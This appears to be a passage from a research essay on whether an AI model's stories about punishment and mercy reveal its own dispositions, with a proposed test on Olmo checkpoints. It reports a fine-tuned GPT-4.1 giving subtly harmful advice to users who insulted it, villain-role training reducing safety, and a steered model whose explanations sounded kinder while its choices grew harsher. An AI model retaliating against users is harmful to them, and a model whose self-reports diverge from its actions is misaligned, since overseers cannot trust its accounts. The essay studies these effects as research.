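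The premise requires evidence that a single tendency inside a model drives both its words and its choices. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for such evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B. They took a direction for altruism from the model's answers to moral dilemmas and steered the model along it while it played economic games. Without steering, the model gave a stranger an average of $15 out of $100. With moderately strong steering, it gave up to $55, and its explanations also shifted, mentioning kindness more and utility less.

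Sun and Zhang then did the same for forgiveness, which they described as giving second chances instead of holding grudges. The games included one where the other player had already betrayed the model's trust and one where the model could pay to punish. The more strongly they steered the model, the more forgiving GPT-4.1-mini rated its answers. Yet the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust game, the punishment game and a game about choosing partners.

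The trust game shows how this can happen. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent only about $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and to dwell on what it might gain by investing. A person can forgive someone and still be wary of lending them money, so some of the conflict may come from which choices are counted as forgiving. Another possible reason is that Sun and Zhang built the direction from written answers, so it may represent talking about forgiveness better than the act of forgiving.

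Either way, the result makes it harder to infer a model's conduct from its stories. If a model's explanation of its own choice can sound more merciful while the choice gets harsher, a merciful ending in a story about other people is even weaker evidence of how the model would act. The result comes from one small model, and another model judged the tone.

*Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person being helped becomes insulting, and the helper responds with friendly-sounding but subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the conversations with insults. This resembles revenge more than retribution, since the assistant was the one insulted,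 and it gave up nothing by giving harmful advice.

Attitudes that a story only implies can also carry over. In another experiment, a helper's body language suggested that he disliked spreadsheets, although he never said so and his advice was good. Kimi K2.6 then chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to like spreadsheets. A narrator who quietly enjoys a cheat's downfall might pass on that attitude in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

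When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. If the same is true of punishment, a kind and competent heroine who ruins a cheat would influence an assistant more than a sadist who does the same.

Two other studies trained models on characters directly. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that training on replies in the voice of a malicious character changed behaviour in unrelated subjects while leaving general knowledge intact. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on 95 fictional roles, one at a time, made it less safe on average, with larger declines for more villainous roles. Pre-training text can also have this kind of effect. *Alignment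 Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model reduced its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Villains in the training data can make a model worse, but the villains a model writes do not show how bad it already is. Writing a story does not change a model's parameters as training does. In *Story Imprinting*, the researchers asked Kimi K2 to write stories about helpers who take revenge. Training on those stories changed GPT-4.1, but they are no evidence that Kimi K2 retaliates when users insult it.

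Marks and colleagues compare training a model to praising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, training a model to write stories on request should mainly make it a better storyteller. But GPT-4.1 was trained in that format, with users requesting stories and the assistant writing them, and it learned to retaliate. *Story Imprinting* notes that its results may conflict with the persona selection model. The analogy may still hold in part, because the child in the play was given the role of a bully. The users in the training data never asked for a helper who takes revenge, so the assistant added that itself.

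### Gentle stories and weak villains

The same four-premise argument can be made for the opposite conclusion, that the model is not vengeful. The premises would be that the model writes forgiving endings and unconvincing villains, that it does so because it prefers mercy, that this preference is the assistant's, and that it guides what the assistant does. This version may be more tempting because it is reassuring and because several studies have found that models write gentle stories, but it is open to the same objections.

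A model might forgive every villain in its fiction, even having murderers taken in by their victims' families, yet punish every unfair split in economic games. It might do so at its own expense, even when nobody will find out and it will never meet the divider again, while leaving alone dividers who earned their larger share. Someone who had read only the stories would call this model merciful, but its choices in the games are what a retributive disposition would produce.

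A model may treat the game as another piece of fiction, since its points and divider are invented, so a test should include choices with effects outside the game. If the model does treat the game as fiction, the game might be no better evidence than the stories, but that is no reason to prefer the stories.

A model somewhat like this one may already exist. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unfair split in the third-party game, yet in Yi and colleagues' benchmark a version of DeepSeek V3 had the largest drop in fidelity from paragons to villains. The two studies may have used different releases, and one model is weak evidence. Still, nobody could have predicted its behaviour in the game from how it portrayed villains.

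A model may write weak villains for several reasons other than mercy. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes training a fiction model from a base model instead of an assistant, on the grounds that an assistant's truthfulness gets in the way of writing unreliable narrators and characters who lie. If that is right, an assistant could be bad at writing a swindler but still willing to punish one, and a strong attachment to honesty might even make it more willing.

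A story can leave wrongdoing unpunished without forgiving it. In the stories that Zhang and colleagues had models continue, the characters mostly kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible and waited. Only 7 of 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. On average, the continuations were also darker in mood than the originals, and the relationships in them were cooler. A cheat in such a story is neither jailed nor forgiven, because the other characters don't act decisively. This may be partly due to the method, which didn't assign anyone to steer the plot towards an ending.

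In her profile, Isolde Varne puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview. But when she faced a decision where using force would have fit her profile, Claude had her back down. It made the same choice when it played the scene without her personality. Such caution would weaken both villains and avenging heroes.

The reverse inference can go through Bayes' rule as well, again with invented numbers. Suppose that post-training makes gentle endings so common that a model without a retributive disposition writes them 90% of the time and a model with one still writes them 80% of the time. A gentle ending then lowers the probability of the disposition from 0.2 to

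0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.88 = 0.18

Mercy would be much better evidence against a retributive disposition in a story where everything points to punishment, such as a courtroom drama with an unrepentant defendant. If a model with the disposition would spare him 10% of the time and one without it would spare him half the time, a merciful ending lowers the probability that the model has the disposition from 0.2 to about 0.05. The internal measurements of Gemma found little malice behind its ratings of a whistleblower. They are also more informative than a gentle story, although they concern how the model judges someone else's motives.

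### A test on the same models

So far, different researchers have studied stories, judgements and costly choices in different models. A better test would measure all three in the same models, at every stage of training. Olmo 3 and 3.1 are good candidates because their developers released a copy after each stage of two training pipelines, Instruct and Think. Nguyen found that the preference for harmless coin flips appeared during DPO in Instruct and never in Think. The Instruct preference data contained pairs of conversational replies, while the Think data contained pairs of strong and weak reasoning. If a preference for punishment comes from training on how an assistant should behave, it should also appear during DPO in Instruct and not appear in Think.

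The test would start with a set of short cases in which someone cheats, each paired with a version in which the same person does nothing wrong. All three measurements would use every case.

For the stories, the model would continue openings in two genres, one where readers expect punishment and one where they expect mercy. Several people would record what happens to the wrongdoer and whether the story presents it as deserved. Base models often fail to finish a story, so the researchers would also write two endings of equal length for each case, one with punishment and one with mercy, and compare the probabilities each copy of the model gives them. A coin flip would add a check that depends less on genre. The text would state that the cheat gets caught if the coin lands heads and escapes if it lands tails, with the sides swapped half the time. Nguyen suggests applying the coin flip to third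 parties as a next step.

For the judgements, the model would state how large a penalty the cheat deserves and, separately, how large a penalty would do some good. It would also predict what it would do as the observer in a game. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for trust games by first asking a model how a person with a given profile would act, then having the model play that person.

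For the costly choices, the model would set the size of the penalty in a single round that nobody else will learn about. Because a model doesn't keep its points, the researchers should add costs and effects that are harder to dismiss. They could adapt the giraffe question so that the estimate decides whether a cheat pays a fine. They could also measure effort. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so a model might work harder on a task that ends with a cheat losing his bonus.

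The main explanations predict different results:

| If this is true | Stories | Judgements | Costly choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only knows its genres | Punishment where the genre expects it, even in the base model | No link to the stories | Little secret punishment |
| Post-training creates a retributive disposition | More punishment after post-training, even where the genre expects mercy | Deserved penalties stay high when they do no good | More secret punishment after post-training |
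| Post-training only softens the writing | Less punishment after post-training | Little change | Little change |
| The model follows a rule against unequal shares | No particular pattern | Condemns those who earned a larger share | Punishes them too |

Given what happened with forgiveness, the researchers should score the model's actions and ignore its explanations. They could then steer the model to test for a common cause. They would take the steering direction from the difference in activations between rounds in which the model paid to punish and similar rounds in which it did not, rather than from written answers. If steering along this direction also changed the endings of the bedtime stories, the punishment and the endings would share a mechanism, and stories would become useful evidence about that model.

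The whole test would have to be run on several model families. The copies of Olmo share most of their training, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unrelated models.
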